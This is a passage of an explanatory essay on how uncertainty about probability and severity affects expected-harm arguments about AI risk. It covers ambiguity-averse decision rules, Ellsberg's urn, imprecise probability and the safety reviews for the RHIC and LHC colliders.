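# How uncertainty about probability and severity should affect expected-harm arguments about AI

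## What an expected-harm argument is, and what uncertainty about its numbers changes

An expected-harm argument multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by its severity and uses the product to decide how much prevention is worth. Engineers argue this way about nuclear plants, economists about climate change, and more and more people about AI. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He calculates that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, which is 0.1% of a world population of a little over eight billion. He adds that he does not know how worried he ought to be.

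His 0.1% has to be an absolute reduction, meaning that the risk falls by a tenth of a percentage point whatever it was before. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) distinguishes this from a relative reduction, which removes a fraction of the starting risk. A 0.1% relative reduction saves about 800,000 lives in expectation if the starting risk is 10%, but about 80,000 if it is 1%. So someone who knows only the relative reduction must also estimate the starting risk to calculate the expected number of lives saved.

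Expected harm is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its severity, which is how bad the harm would be in lives, money or welfare. As Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the most likely number of deaths from an experiment with a tiny chance of destroying the Earth is zero. The expected number can still be large, because it averages over all the outcomes, including the very improbable ones. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them (*Article 3*, European Commission text).

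The choice of severity can matter more than the choice of probability. Gowers counts people now alive. Nick Bostrom, whose calculation Thorstad examines, counts the 10^16 people who could live if humanity stayed on Earth for another billion years, so cutting the risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Economists measure the harm in money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives a version without arithmetic, comparing the warnings from AI laboratories to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe.

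Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes like the accident records aircraft makers have. This leaves second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probability or severity itself. In *Second-Order Probabilities and Belief Functions*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (1987) gives the example of a doctor who readily states the lung cancer risk of men who smoke two packs a day but hesitates to state it for a particular smoker. Baron suggests reading the "true" probability as the one a person would assign given some specified further information, such as a test result or a second expert's opinion. Second-order uncertainty is then a spread of belief over which probability the person would assign given that information. When the evidence does not fix a single probability, or even a defensible set of weights over the candidates, the situation is called ambiguity.

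### The safeguard example

Suppose a decision-maker thinks the probability of catastrophe is either 0.1% or 10%, and considers the two figures equally likely. The catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A safeguard costing 10 units would halve the probability, whichever figure is right. Whether the safeguard is worth its cost depends on which single probability the decision-maker uses to represent the two.

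| Probability used | Expected loss | Value of the safeguard | Buy at 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low figure) | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 1% (geometric mean) | 10 | 5 | No |
| 5.05% (arithmetic mean) | 50.5 | 25.25 | Yes |
| 10% (high figure) | 100 | 50 | Yes |

The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two figures, is the wrong number for this decision, although it has some appeal because it sits midway between them in orders of magnitude and keeps the larger figure from dominating the smaller. Imagine 2,000 decision-makers in the same position, half facing the low risk and half the high one. About one catastrophe will strike the first thousand and about 100 the second, which makes 101 in 2,000, or 5.05%. Someone who used the geometric mean, 1%, would expect only 20.

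The general reason lies in the expected-utility rule, the standard theory of rational choice, which ranks options by the probability-weighted average of how much the decision-maker values their outcomes. Write p for the unknown probability, u(C) for the value of catastrophe, u(N) for the value of no catastrophe, and E for an average over one's credences. Then

E[p·u(C) + (1 − p)·u(N)] = E[p]·u(C) + (1 − E[p])·u(N).

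Only the mean of p appears on the right. Two people with the same mean therefore get the same answer, even if one is sure that p is 5.05% and the other thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, the decision analyst Ronald Howard (1988) states, for nuclear plant failures, that consistency requires using the mean of the distribution, not the median, for a single occurrence without further information.

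So uncertainty alone is no reason to discount an expected harm, or to increase it. Someone who starts with a flat 1% probability, then widens the range but keeps the mean at 1%, has no reason to change the decision. Spreading belief evenly in orders of magnitude does raise the mean. If the probability is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher than 1%, the mean is 5.05%. The safeguard breaks even at a mean of 2%, so a sceptic who wants to refuse it must put less than about 19% credence in the higher figure.

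Howard's result holds when there is one event, one decision, no further information, and a loss whose size does not depend on which probability is right. If any of these conditions fails, the mean probability may not be enough to make the decision, even for someone who maximises expected utility.

### When probability and severity move together

If p and the severity S are both uncertain, expected harm is the mean of their product, and

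E[pS] = E[p]·E[S] + Cov(p, S).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when high probabilities go with high severities and negative when they go with low ones. Suppose the catastrophe would kill one million people in the low-risk world and one billion in the high-risk world. The expected toll is then 1,000 deaths in the first world and 100 million in the second, which average to about 50 million when the worlds are weighted equally. Multiplying the mean probability by the mean severity gives about 25 million, half the correct figure. If the severities are swapped, so that the unlikely catastrophe is the larger one, the two means stay the same but the expected toll drops to 550,000. In this example, someone who reports only separate ranges for probability and severity leaves the expected toll uncertain by a factor of about ninety.

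Official methods have left out this term. Several US programmes ranked terrorist threats to infrastructure by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) lists the formula's failure to adjust for correlations among these three factors as one of its basic limitations.

For AI, it is not obvious whether the covariance is positive or negative. If advanced systems turn out to be hard to control, a disaster might well be both more likely and more severe, which pushes the covariance up. Thorstad points to a negative link that appears once severity includes the loss of future generations. A dangerous world has fewer expected future lives to lose, because something else is likely to prevent them. He reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their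 models, the programme costs $18 to $50 per life-year saved if total extinction risk is 1% a century, and $7,100 to $20,000 if it is 20%. On this accounting, people who think extinction is very likely from several causes should expect less benefit from slightly reducing one of them. The effect nearly vanishes if only people now alive count.

### When the exposure repeats

Suppose next that the risk in each year is either 0.1% or 10%, with equal probability. The chance of surviving 50 years is 95% at the lower risk and 0.5% at the higher, which averages to about 48%. Compounding the mean risk of 5.05% over 50 years gives only 7.5%. Using the mean risk also overstates the value of precautions. A safeguard that halved the risk in every year would raise the chance of survival by about 5 percentage points, but a calculation from the mean risk gives an increase of about 20 points.

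John Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials*, explains the difference with a cave full of urns. If each draw comes from a newly picked urn, only the average urn matters, and 7.5% would be correct. If every draw comes from the same unknown urn, one has to work out the result for each possible urn before averaging. Myers considers the second case the realistic one. It seems right for AI too, at least for the part of the risk that depends on lasting facts such as how hard the systems are to control. Myers agrees that the two cases give the same answer for a single draw.

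Years without a catastrophe are also evidence about the risk. After ten of them, the decision-maker's credence in the high figure should fall from 50% to 26%, and the mean risk for the following year from 5.05% to 2.7%. Conversely, Howard argues that one accident in a group of supposedly safe nuclear plants can sharply raise the probability of a second. In our example, a first catastrophe, if anyone survived it, would raise the next year's risk to 9.9%. The same averaging applies to the discounting of delayed rewards when the yearly chance of losing a reward is unknown. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result of Sozou's in which the decision-maker weights each possible loss rate by its probability, and the resulting discount curve falls steeply at first and then flattens.

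Over very long periods this flattening can outweigh every other factor. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a model with a fixed extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, because it leaves a chance of only about 10^-43 of lasting another million years. Assigning just 1% credence to a yearly risk of 1 in ten million raises that chance to about 0.9%. Nearly all of the expected future then comes from the case the modeller thought improbable. Thorstad's complaint about Bostrom's figure concerns the same compounding, but works back from a chance of survival to the risk it requires. Even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving the full billion years requires an extinction risk below about two in a million per century, so the "tiny" reduction Bostrom describes may be an enormous achievement.

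### When it pays to wait

A decision-maker who can learn which figure is right could do so before deciding whether to buy the safeguard. Buying it at once is worth 25.25 − 10 = 15.25 units. If a free and instant study revealed the true probability, the decision-maker would buy only in the high-risk world, gaining 40 units half the time, or 20 on average. The study is therefore worth 20 − 15.25 = 4.75 units. That value depends on the probability being uncertain, so the study would be worth nothing to someone sure of 5.05%.

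Real studies take time, and the danger continues while they run. If the safeguard still costs 10 later, waiting is better than buying now only if less than 19% of the safeguard's benefit is lost during the delay. This is a real but limited argument for delay, and it fails if nobody can say what observation would distinguish the two worlds before the catastrophe did.

Baron mentions a related case, a legal ceiling on the probability of a nuclear accident. If the ceiling were 6%, the mean of 5.05% would be within the limit, but there would be an even chance that better information would show a violation. A regulator who has to certify compliance therefore cares about the whole range of probabilities the accident might have, not just the mean.

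### When utility is not proportional to the loss

Expected utility theory allows a billion deaths to count as more or less than a thousand times worse than a million. If the loss is known to be 1,000 units, this choice affects only the weight given to the catastrophe, and an uncertain probability can still be replaced by its mean. When severity is uncertain, its mean may not be enough to determine expected harm. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be 100 or 1,900 units, so that its mean is still 1,000. If harm grows with the square of the loss, expected harm is 81% higher than for a certain loss of 1,000. If harm grows with the square root, it is 15% lower. Uncertainty about severity can therefore raise or lower expected harm, depending on whether additional deaths count for more or less than earlier ones.

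Thresholds have a similar effect when trials repeat. Myers gives the example of a computer program that makes 100 attempts at a task, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. If the success rate is known to be 50%, the scores cluster around zero. If the rate is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, they cluster around −50 or +50, still averaging zero. Suppose a score of −30 or lower means ruin. The program is then ruined about 0.2% of the time with the known rate and about half the time with the unknown one. But a program that must reach +30 to survive should prefer the unknown rate. Myers concludes that agents will tend to be conservative when they start from a comfortable position and to gamble when they are already in trouble.

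### Discount, amplify or no change

Many people find it hard to accept that a guess should count for as much as a measurement. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Amanda Shendruk, 2026) responds to Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign", with no agreed method or data behind it, and would give it no weight. This is the strongest form of the discount answer. But under expected utility, refusing the safeguard also relies on a number, since it makes sense only if the mean probability is below 2%, and the lack of data does not establish that either. Justifying a discount requires evidence that such estimates tend to be too high, or a different decision rule, such as one that includes ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities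 over unknown ones.

Others answer that uncertainty should strengthen the argument. Most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the pessimists are right (50 of the 50.5 units in the safeguard example), and the imbalance grows if severity has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as they get larger. Howard's result supports the remaining answer, that uncertainty should change nothing. For a single decision with a fixed loss and nothing more to learn, a 5% chance of catastrophe justifies the same spending whether it comes from averaging wild guesses or from a century of accident records, provided that 5% is the mean in both cases.

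## Betting on an urn of unknown contents

Expected utility settles the safeguard decision only for someone who has a mean probability and is willing to act on it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Many later economists rejected the distinction, arguing that a person's choices among bets reveal a probability for any event.

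Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied with a set of bets from which nobody can infer a probability. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and can win $100 on these terms:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
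| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred I to II, and IV to III. If they were acting on probabilities, preferring I to II would mean they thought red more likely than black. Preferring IV to III would mean they thought "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore black more likely than red, so no set of probabilities fits both preferences. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV, so the payoff for yellow should not affect either choice. Both favoured bets have a known chance of winning, one third for I and two thirds for IV.

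Ellsberg did not think these people were making a mistake. He put the bets to leading decision theorists and asked them to reconsider their answers in light of the axioms. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the axioms, but others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, stood by choices that violated them. The poll was informal, the money was imaginary, and a minority preferred the bets with unknown chances. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, ran a version with ten red balls and twenty black or white ones, and found ambiguity aversion to be only a secondary phenomenon. The pattern may therefore be less common than its fame suggests. But Ellsberg's main claim was that reasonable people can endorse these choices after reflection, which can be true even if most people don't make them.

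For Ellsberg, ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information. It can therefore be high despite plenty of evidence if experts disagree about that evidence.

### Rules built on the worst case

The oldest rule for choosing without probabilities is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can't explain the urn choices, because every bet has the same worst outcome, $0. It also gives a strange answer in the safeguard example, where the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 units without the safeguard and 1,010 with it, since the catastrophe may happen anyway. A strict follower of maximin would refuse any costly safeguard that left some chance of catastrophe, however small.

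Later versions compare worst expectations, not worst outcomes. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in 1989, let the decision-maker hold a set C of probabilities and value an option f at

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where E_P is the expectation calculated with probability P. In the urn, the worst-case chances of winning bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which reproduces the usual choices.

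Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the formula from axioms about preference. They weaken Savage's requirements so that a preference between two options must stay the same when both are mixed with the same sure prospect, but may change when both are mixed with another gamble. They also assume that someone indifferent between two gambles likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. A person might prefer the mixture because tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow gives a one-third chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms acts as if they used the formula with some set C. The theorem doesn't show that C matches the range the evidence supports, so a cautious person and a bold one could see the same evidence and act on different sets.

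For the safeguard example, let C contain every probability from 0.1% to 10%. The expected payoffs at the two ends are:

| | Probability 0.1% | Probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | −1 | −100 |
| With the safeguard | −10.5 | −60 |

The worst case is −60 with the safeguard and −100 without it, so a maxmin decision-maker buys.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which gives weight α to the worst expectation and 1 − α to the best:

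V(f) = α · min E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) · max E_P[u(f)].

With the safeguard this comes to −(10.5 + 49.5α), and without it to −(1 + 99α). The decision-maker buys the safeguard if α is more than about 0.19. Under expected utility, a sceptic's credence in the high figure had to stay below the same 19%, because α enters this calculation in the same way as that credence. But α represents an attitude, so no evidence about AI could show that someone's α was wrong.

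Savage introduced minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of an option f under a probability P is the expected utility of the best option under P minus that of f. Buying has a regret of 9.5 units if the true probability is 0.1%, and not buying has a regret of 40 if it is 10%, so the rule favours buying.

An awkward feature of this rule is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose there is also a venture that gains 35 units in the low-risk world and loses 200 in the high-risk one. A regret minimiser rejects it because its maximum regret is 140. But its availability raises the maximum regret of buying the safeguard to 45.5, while the maximum regret of going without stays at 40, so the regret minimiser now refuses the safeguard.

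### Keeping the credences

None of these three rules uses the information that the two figures are equally likely. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a rule in 2005, the smooth ambiguity model, that does use it. The decision-maker calculates the expected utility under each probability, transforms each result with a function φ, and averages the transformed values using credences over the probabilities:

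V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_P[u(f)])],

where μ stands for those credences. If φ is a straight line, this reduces to expected utility. If φ bends downwards, bad expectations count for more than good ones, and the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity.

If φ(x) = −exp(−0.02x), the average without the safeguard is that of exp(0.02) and exp(2), or 4.20, which is as bad as a known expected loss of 71.8 units. With the safeguard, the average of exp(0.21) and exp(1.2) is 2.28, equivalent to a loss of 41.1 units. Buying the safeguard therefore gives a net gain of about 31 units, compared with 15.25 under expected utility. The parameter 0.02 is only an illustration. The gain returns to 15.25 as the parameter approaches zero and approaches the 40 units under maxmin as it grows.

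Ambiguity aversion favours the safeguard here because the safeguard, like insurance, reduces the gap between the good and bad expectations from 99 units to 49.5. Someone who instead applied the worst-case rule to the difference their purchase makes, which ranges from −9.5 to +40, would not buy it.

### Leaving the options unranked

Supporters of imprecise probability, such as Peter Walley and Isaac Levi, represent a belief by a set of probabilities and do not require the set to rank the options in every case. Under Walley's rule of maximality, an option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Under Levi's rule, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. With two options and an unbroken range of probabilities, the two rules permit the same options.

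Under maximality, buying and refusing the safeguard are both permissible because the range from 0.1% to 10% includes its 2% break-even point. This differs from indifference, since an indifferent person would buy if the price fell from 10 to 9, but under maximality both choices would still be permissible.

The highest price that each rule would justify gives a finer comparison than the verdict at 10:

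| Rule | Verdict at a price of 10 | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal credences | Buy | 25.25 |
| Maxmin expected utility | Buy | 50 |
| Weighted best-and-worst | Buy if α exceeds 0.19 | 0.5 + 49.5α |
| Minimax regret | Buy | 25.25 |
| Smooth ambiguity, parameter 0.02 | Buy | About 41 |
| Maximality | Either | Any limit from 0.5 to 50 |

Minimax regret gives the same price as expected utility only because the credences are equal. If the high figure became less likely, only the expected-utility price would fall.

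Maximality doesn't require inventing a precise number, but it permits someone to buy the safeguard for 10 units and then sell it for 5, ending up unprotected and 5 units poorer. The natural reply is to apply the rule to whole plans, which forbids buying and then selling because that plan is worse than never buying on every probability in the set. But the decision-maker then has to remember earlier choices and treat them as binding, even when each new choice seems permissible on its own.

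### How unlikely is the worst case?

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gave the best-known objection to maximin while criticizing John Rawls, who had used the rule to derive principles of justice. If you followed maximin, you could never cross a street, because a car might hit you. Or suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires you to fly out at once. The plane might crash, so under maximin you must take the New York job, no matter how unlikely the crash is or how much better the Chicago job would be.

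Maxmin expected utility handles this case well, because someone who knows the probability of a crash can use that probability. Harsanyi's objection applies again when the decision-maker has views about which probabilities in the set are plausible. Suppose credence in the 10% figure drops from 50% to 1%. The mean probability is then about 0.2%, so the safeguard is worth about 1 unit under expected utility, but the maxmin decision-maker would still pay up to 50 units as long as 10% stays in the set. Under the smooth rule, with the same parameter as before, the highest price falls to about 2.7 units. The smooth rule therefore answers much of the objection, but it requires credences over the probabilities, which the decision-maker may not have.

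Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who writes on regulation, defends a narrow use of maximin. In *‘We simply do not know’* (Sunstein, 2024), he replies to the charge that people who follow maximin must be infinitely averse to risk. He argues that under pure uncertainty they are not ignoring a small probability, because no probability is known. This is right for pure uncertainty, but Sunstein also thinks such cases are rare and that regulators can usually put some bounds on a probability. He accepts that the objection can work when those bounds are available.

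Rawls recommended maximin only where probabilities are unavailable, the chooser cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options could end in disaster. Sunstein notes that the advice is close to trivial when all these conditions hold, since nobody objects to removing a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing to do it. But real precautions require some sacrifice. A society that tried to eliminate each of a thousand possible catastrophes might spend everything on the first and have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. He adds that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean giving up large gains in health, safety and income.

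He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their potential gains are similar, and following the rule sacrifices relatively little. In the safeguard example, the rule gives up at most 9.5 units to avoid a worst-case expectation 40 units lower, so the case for it is fairly good. The case would be much weaker for banning a technology that might bring enormous benefits. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though he allows exceptions such as fat-tailed harms and probabilities that nobody can assign. A Lawfare article is more favourable and gives AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for a maximin approach.

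These defences leave open how to choose the set. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose version of the precautionary principle Sunstein discusses, would count only "realistic" threats, but deciding which threats are realistic is itself a judgement about probability. That judgement matters a great deal under maxmin. Raising the top of the range from 10% to 20% doubles the highest acceptable price of the safeguard, from 50 units to 100, even if nobody thinks 20% is at all likely.

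### Free information and changes of mind

Someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information, because they can always ignore it. An ambiguity-averse person sometimes does. Suppose a maxmin player has chosen bet IV, on black or yellow, over bet III, on red or yellow. Before revealing the ball, a helper offers to tell the player whether it is yellow and then let them switch bets.

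If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, it must be one of the 30 red balls or the unknown number of black ones, so the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. A player who updates every probability in the set by Bayes' rule and judges each bet by its worst case now prefers red, and switches to bet III. So the player who accepts the information ends up with bet III whatever the helper says. Before the helper said anything, that bet had a worst-case chance of winning of only 1/3, against 2/3 for bet IV. If the player values money in proportion to its amount, it would be worth paying up to $33 to keep the helper quiet.

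The player could plan to stay with bet IV after hearing the answer and keep to that plan, but this means acting against the preference they have at the time. The alternative is to enlarge the set of probabilities until the plan and the later preference agree. The enlarged set would have to combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the other balls. It would then include an urn containing only red balls, although the player knows that exactly 30 are red. On that set, bet IV has a worst-case chance of zero, so the player prefers bet III from the start. This restores consistency, but the rule no longer explains the preference for bet IV over bet III, one of the choices it was meant to explain.

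The problem is milder in the safeguard example. A study that revealed the true probability was worth 4.75 units under expected utility. It is worth nothing to a maxmin decision-maker, because the worst case is −60 with or without it. A regret minimiser would pay up to 9.5 units for it, since it would remove all regret apart from its own cost. The rules therefore imply different limits on research spending even when they lead to the same choice about the safeguard.

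### Sets that are slow to learn

People who use sets of probabilities can also fail to learn from evidence, a problem called inertia. Suppose a decision-maker has no idea how much credence to give the 10% figure, so their set includes every value strictly between 0 and 1. After ten years without a catastrophe, a credence of 50% falls to 26%, as before, and every other credence in the set falls too. But the updated set still contains values arbitrarily close to 1, because the original set did, so the range is the same as it was at the start.

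A narrower set avoids this. If the credences run from 10% to 90%, then after ten quiet years they run from about 4% to 76%. But the decision-maker has to rule out some credences at the start without evidence against them, which is a milder form of the arbitrariness that imprecise probabilities were meant to avoid.

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024), in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, used simulations to test whether the difficulty extends beyond such extreme sets. Their computer players bet on coins whose chance of heads, unknown to the players, was 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1. In each of 1,000 games, a player saw four tosses and could bet on the fifth, keeping what it had learned from earlier games. For each game, a number δ was drawn at random between 0 and 1. A bet on heads won 1 − δ or lost δ, a bet on tails won δ or lost 1 − δ, and abstaining paid nothing.

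One player, called Stan, began with a single flat prior, which treats every bias as equally likely, and maximised expected winnings. The others began with sets of priors, some leaning towards heads and some towards tails, and used nine different decision rules. Stan earned significantly more on average over the games and biases. Some of the other players matched Stan at certain biases, but none did better. Stan was also better at avoiding net losses, which is more surprising because caution is often given as a reason for using sets of priors. The players who abstained missed early winnings that would have helped offset their later losses.

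The reason is that wide sets take longer to narrow. After four heads in four tosses, the flat prior gives a probability of 83% for another head. Suppose a set includes one prior equivalent to adding eight imaginary tails to the flat prior, and another equivalent to adding eight imaginary heads. After the same four tosses, the set's probabilities run from 36% to 93%, a range too wide to settle which way to bet for many values of δ. In a follow-up, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) tried a different method of updating, which always gives bounds at least as tight from the same starting beliefs and evidence, but the disadvantage remained.

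The game favours a precise reasoner. Its stakes are small and symmetrical, the evidence is reliable and arrives quickly, and one of the two bets always has an expected value of at least zero, so abstaining never does better on average than choosing the right bet. The results are good evidence that suspending judgement leads to worse outcomes when people can learn from repeated trials. They are much weaker evidence about a single possible catastrophe, where people may be unable to recover from a wrong bet and may have no earlier trials to learn from.

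## Collider safety: the chance that the risk calculation is wrong

Physicists can't learn from repeated trials how likely a particle collider is to destroy the Earth, so they have to calculate it. The question became public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A letter in Scientific American suggested that it might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) says his reply seems to have started a new fear, about strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet.

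### How small a risk is small enough?

Brookhaven's director commissioned *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, which concluded that well-established physics rules out every proposed disaster. The review also presented evidence that depends less on theory, from cosmic rays, fast particles that were colliding throughout the universe long before anyone built accelerators. One scenario was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, destroying everything. About 10^47 comparable collisions have already happened close enough for the effects to have reached us, and RHIC would add only 2 × 10^11, so the risk is below about 2 × 10^-36.

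Strangelets were harder to rule out this way. The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, but a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would usually be moving fast and would probably break up in the lunar soil. A head-on collision between two beams in a collider could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Depending on how strangelets were assumed to form, the Moon's survival limited the risk over RHIC's ten-year life to 1 in 50 billion, 1 in 500,000 or 1 in 100,000, or gave no limit. Jaffe and colleagues considered the assumptions that gave no limit bizarre, and based their conclusion on theory.

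Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them, but astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years. This low rate limited the risk to 2 × 10^-8, or 1 in 50 million, over the ten years. Dar and his colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years.

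Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) criticized these reassurances. If the yearly risk were at the limit Dar and colleagues derived, the chance of destroying the Earth within those 500 million years would be 63%. Over ten years, their limit is 2 × 10^-8, which for six billion people allows up to 120 expected deaths. The 1 in 100,000 limit allows up to 60,000. Kent doubted that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the phrase and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable.

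For comparison, Kent used British radiation policy, which does not accept more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. The same standard would limit the risk of killing everyone on Earth to about 10^-15 a year, and counting future generations could lower the limit to 10^-22. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help set them.

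Kent stresses that these limits are upper bounds, not estimates. The true risk could be zero even if the available evidence only shows that it is below 1 in 50 million. His criticism is convincing against anyone who relied on the cosmic-ray limits alone, but it does not address the theoretical arguments, on which the case for safety mainly rested. Deciding whether RHIC was safe enough also requires knowing how far to trust those arguments.

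### What a calculated risk leaves out

The safety case for the next collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gave some reason for doubt. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) traces how it changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. According to CERN's 2003 safety report, such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but in 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned a new analysis. Johnson suspects that the physicists were working towards a conclusion they had already reached. That is possible, but repairing a flawed argument is also what careful scientists should do.

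By 2008 CERN had stopped giving probabilities. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reported that the equivalent of 10^31 LHC programmes had already taken place in nature and that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author, mentioned a figure below 10^-40 in a talk, but Johnson notes that this was the chance that a particular white dwarf star would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. The figure assumes that physicists have correctly worked out what such black holes would do to the star.

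Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this kind of assumption explicit. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. The probability that matters for the decision is

P(X) = P(X given A) · P(A) + P(X given not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the reported figure. Even if the report had found the catastrophe impossible, the total would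 still be one in a million.

This still follows the expected-utility rule of using the mean probability, and the report's figure is only one of the two values being averaged.

### How often are such arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues estimate the rate of flawed arguments from several kinds of evidence. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model estimates that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals make dosing errors in 1 to 2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of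 at least one error.

An argument can also fail when its arithmetic is right. Ord and colleagues therefore distinguish the calculation from the model, which represents the particular situation, and from the theory behind the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

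None of these rates exactly matches the one in the formula. Retractions miss errors that nobody has noticed, and most copying mistakes would not overturn a paper's conclusion. Biomedicine may also be a poor guide to physics. The collider literature may be better evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that we could not have observed the Earth's destruction, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. RHIC had then been running for five years. They offered a new limit of 10^-12 a year for accelerators, based on how late the Earth formed. Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that their argument for this limit contained a "fundamental error". If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's formation date is no evidence of that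 rate. Kent later corrected a factor of two in the 2004 paper.

Given this record, one in a thousand looks too low for the chance that any single argument has a serious flaw. But none of these errors gave a positive reason to think that colliders were dangerous, so the same history suggests that P(X given not A) is small.

### Adding a second argument

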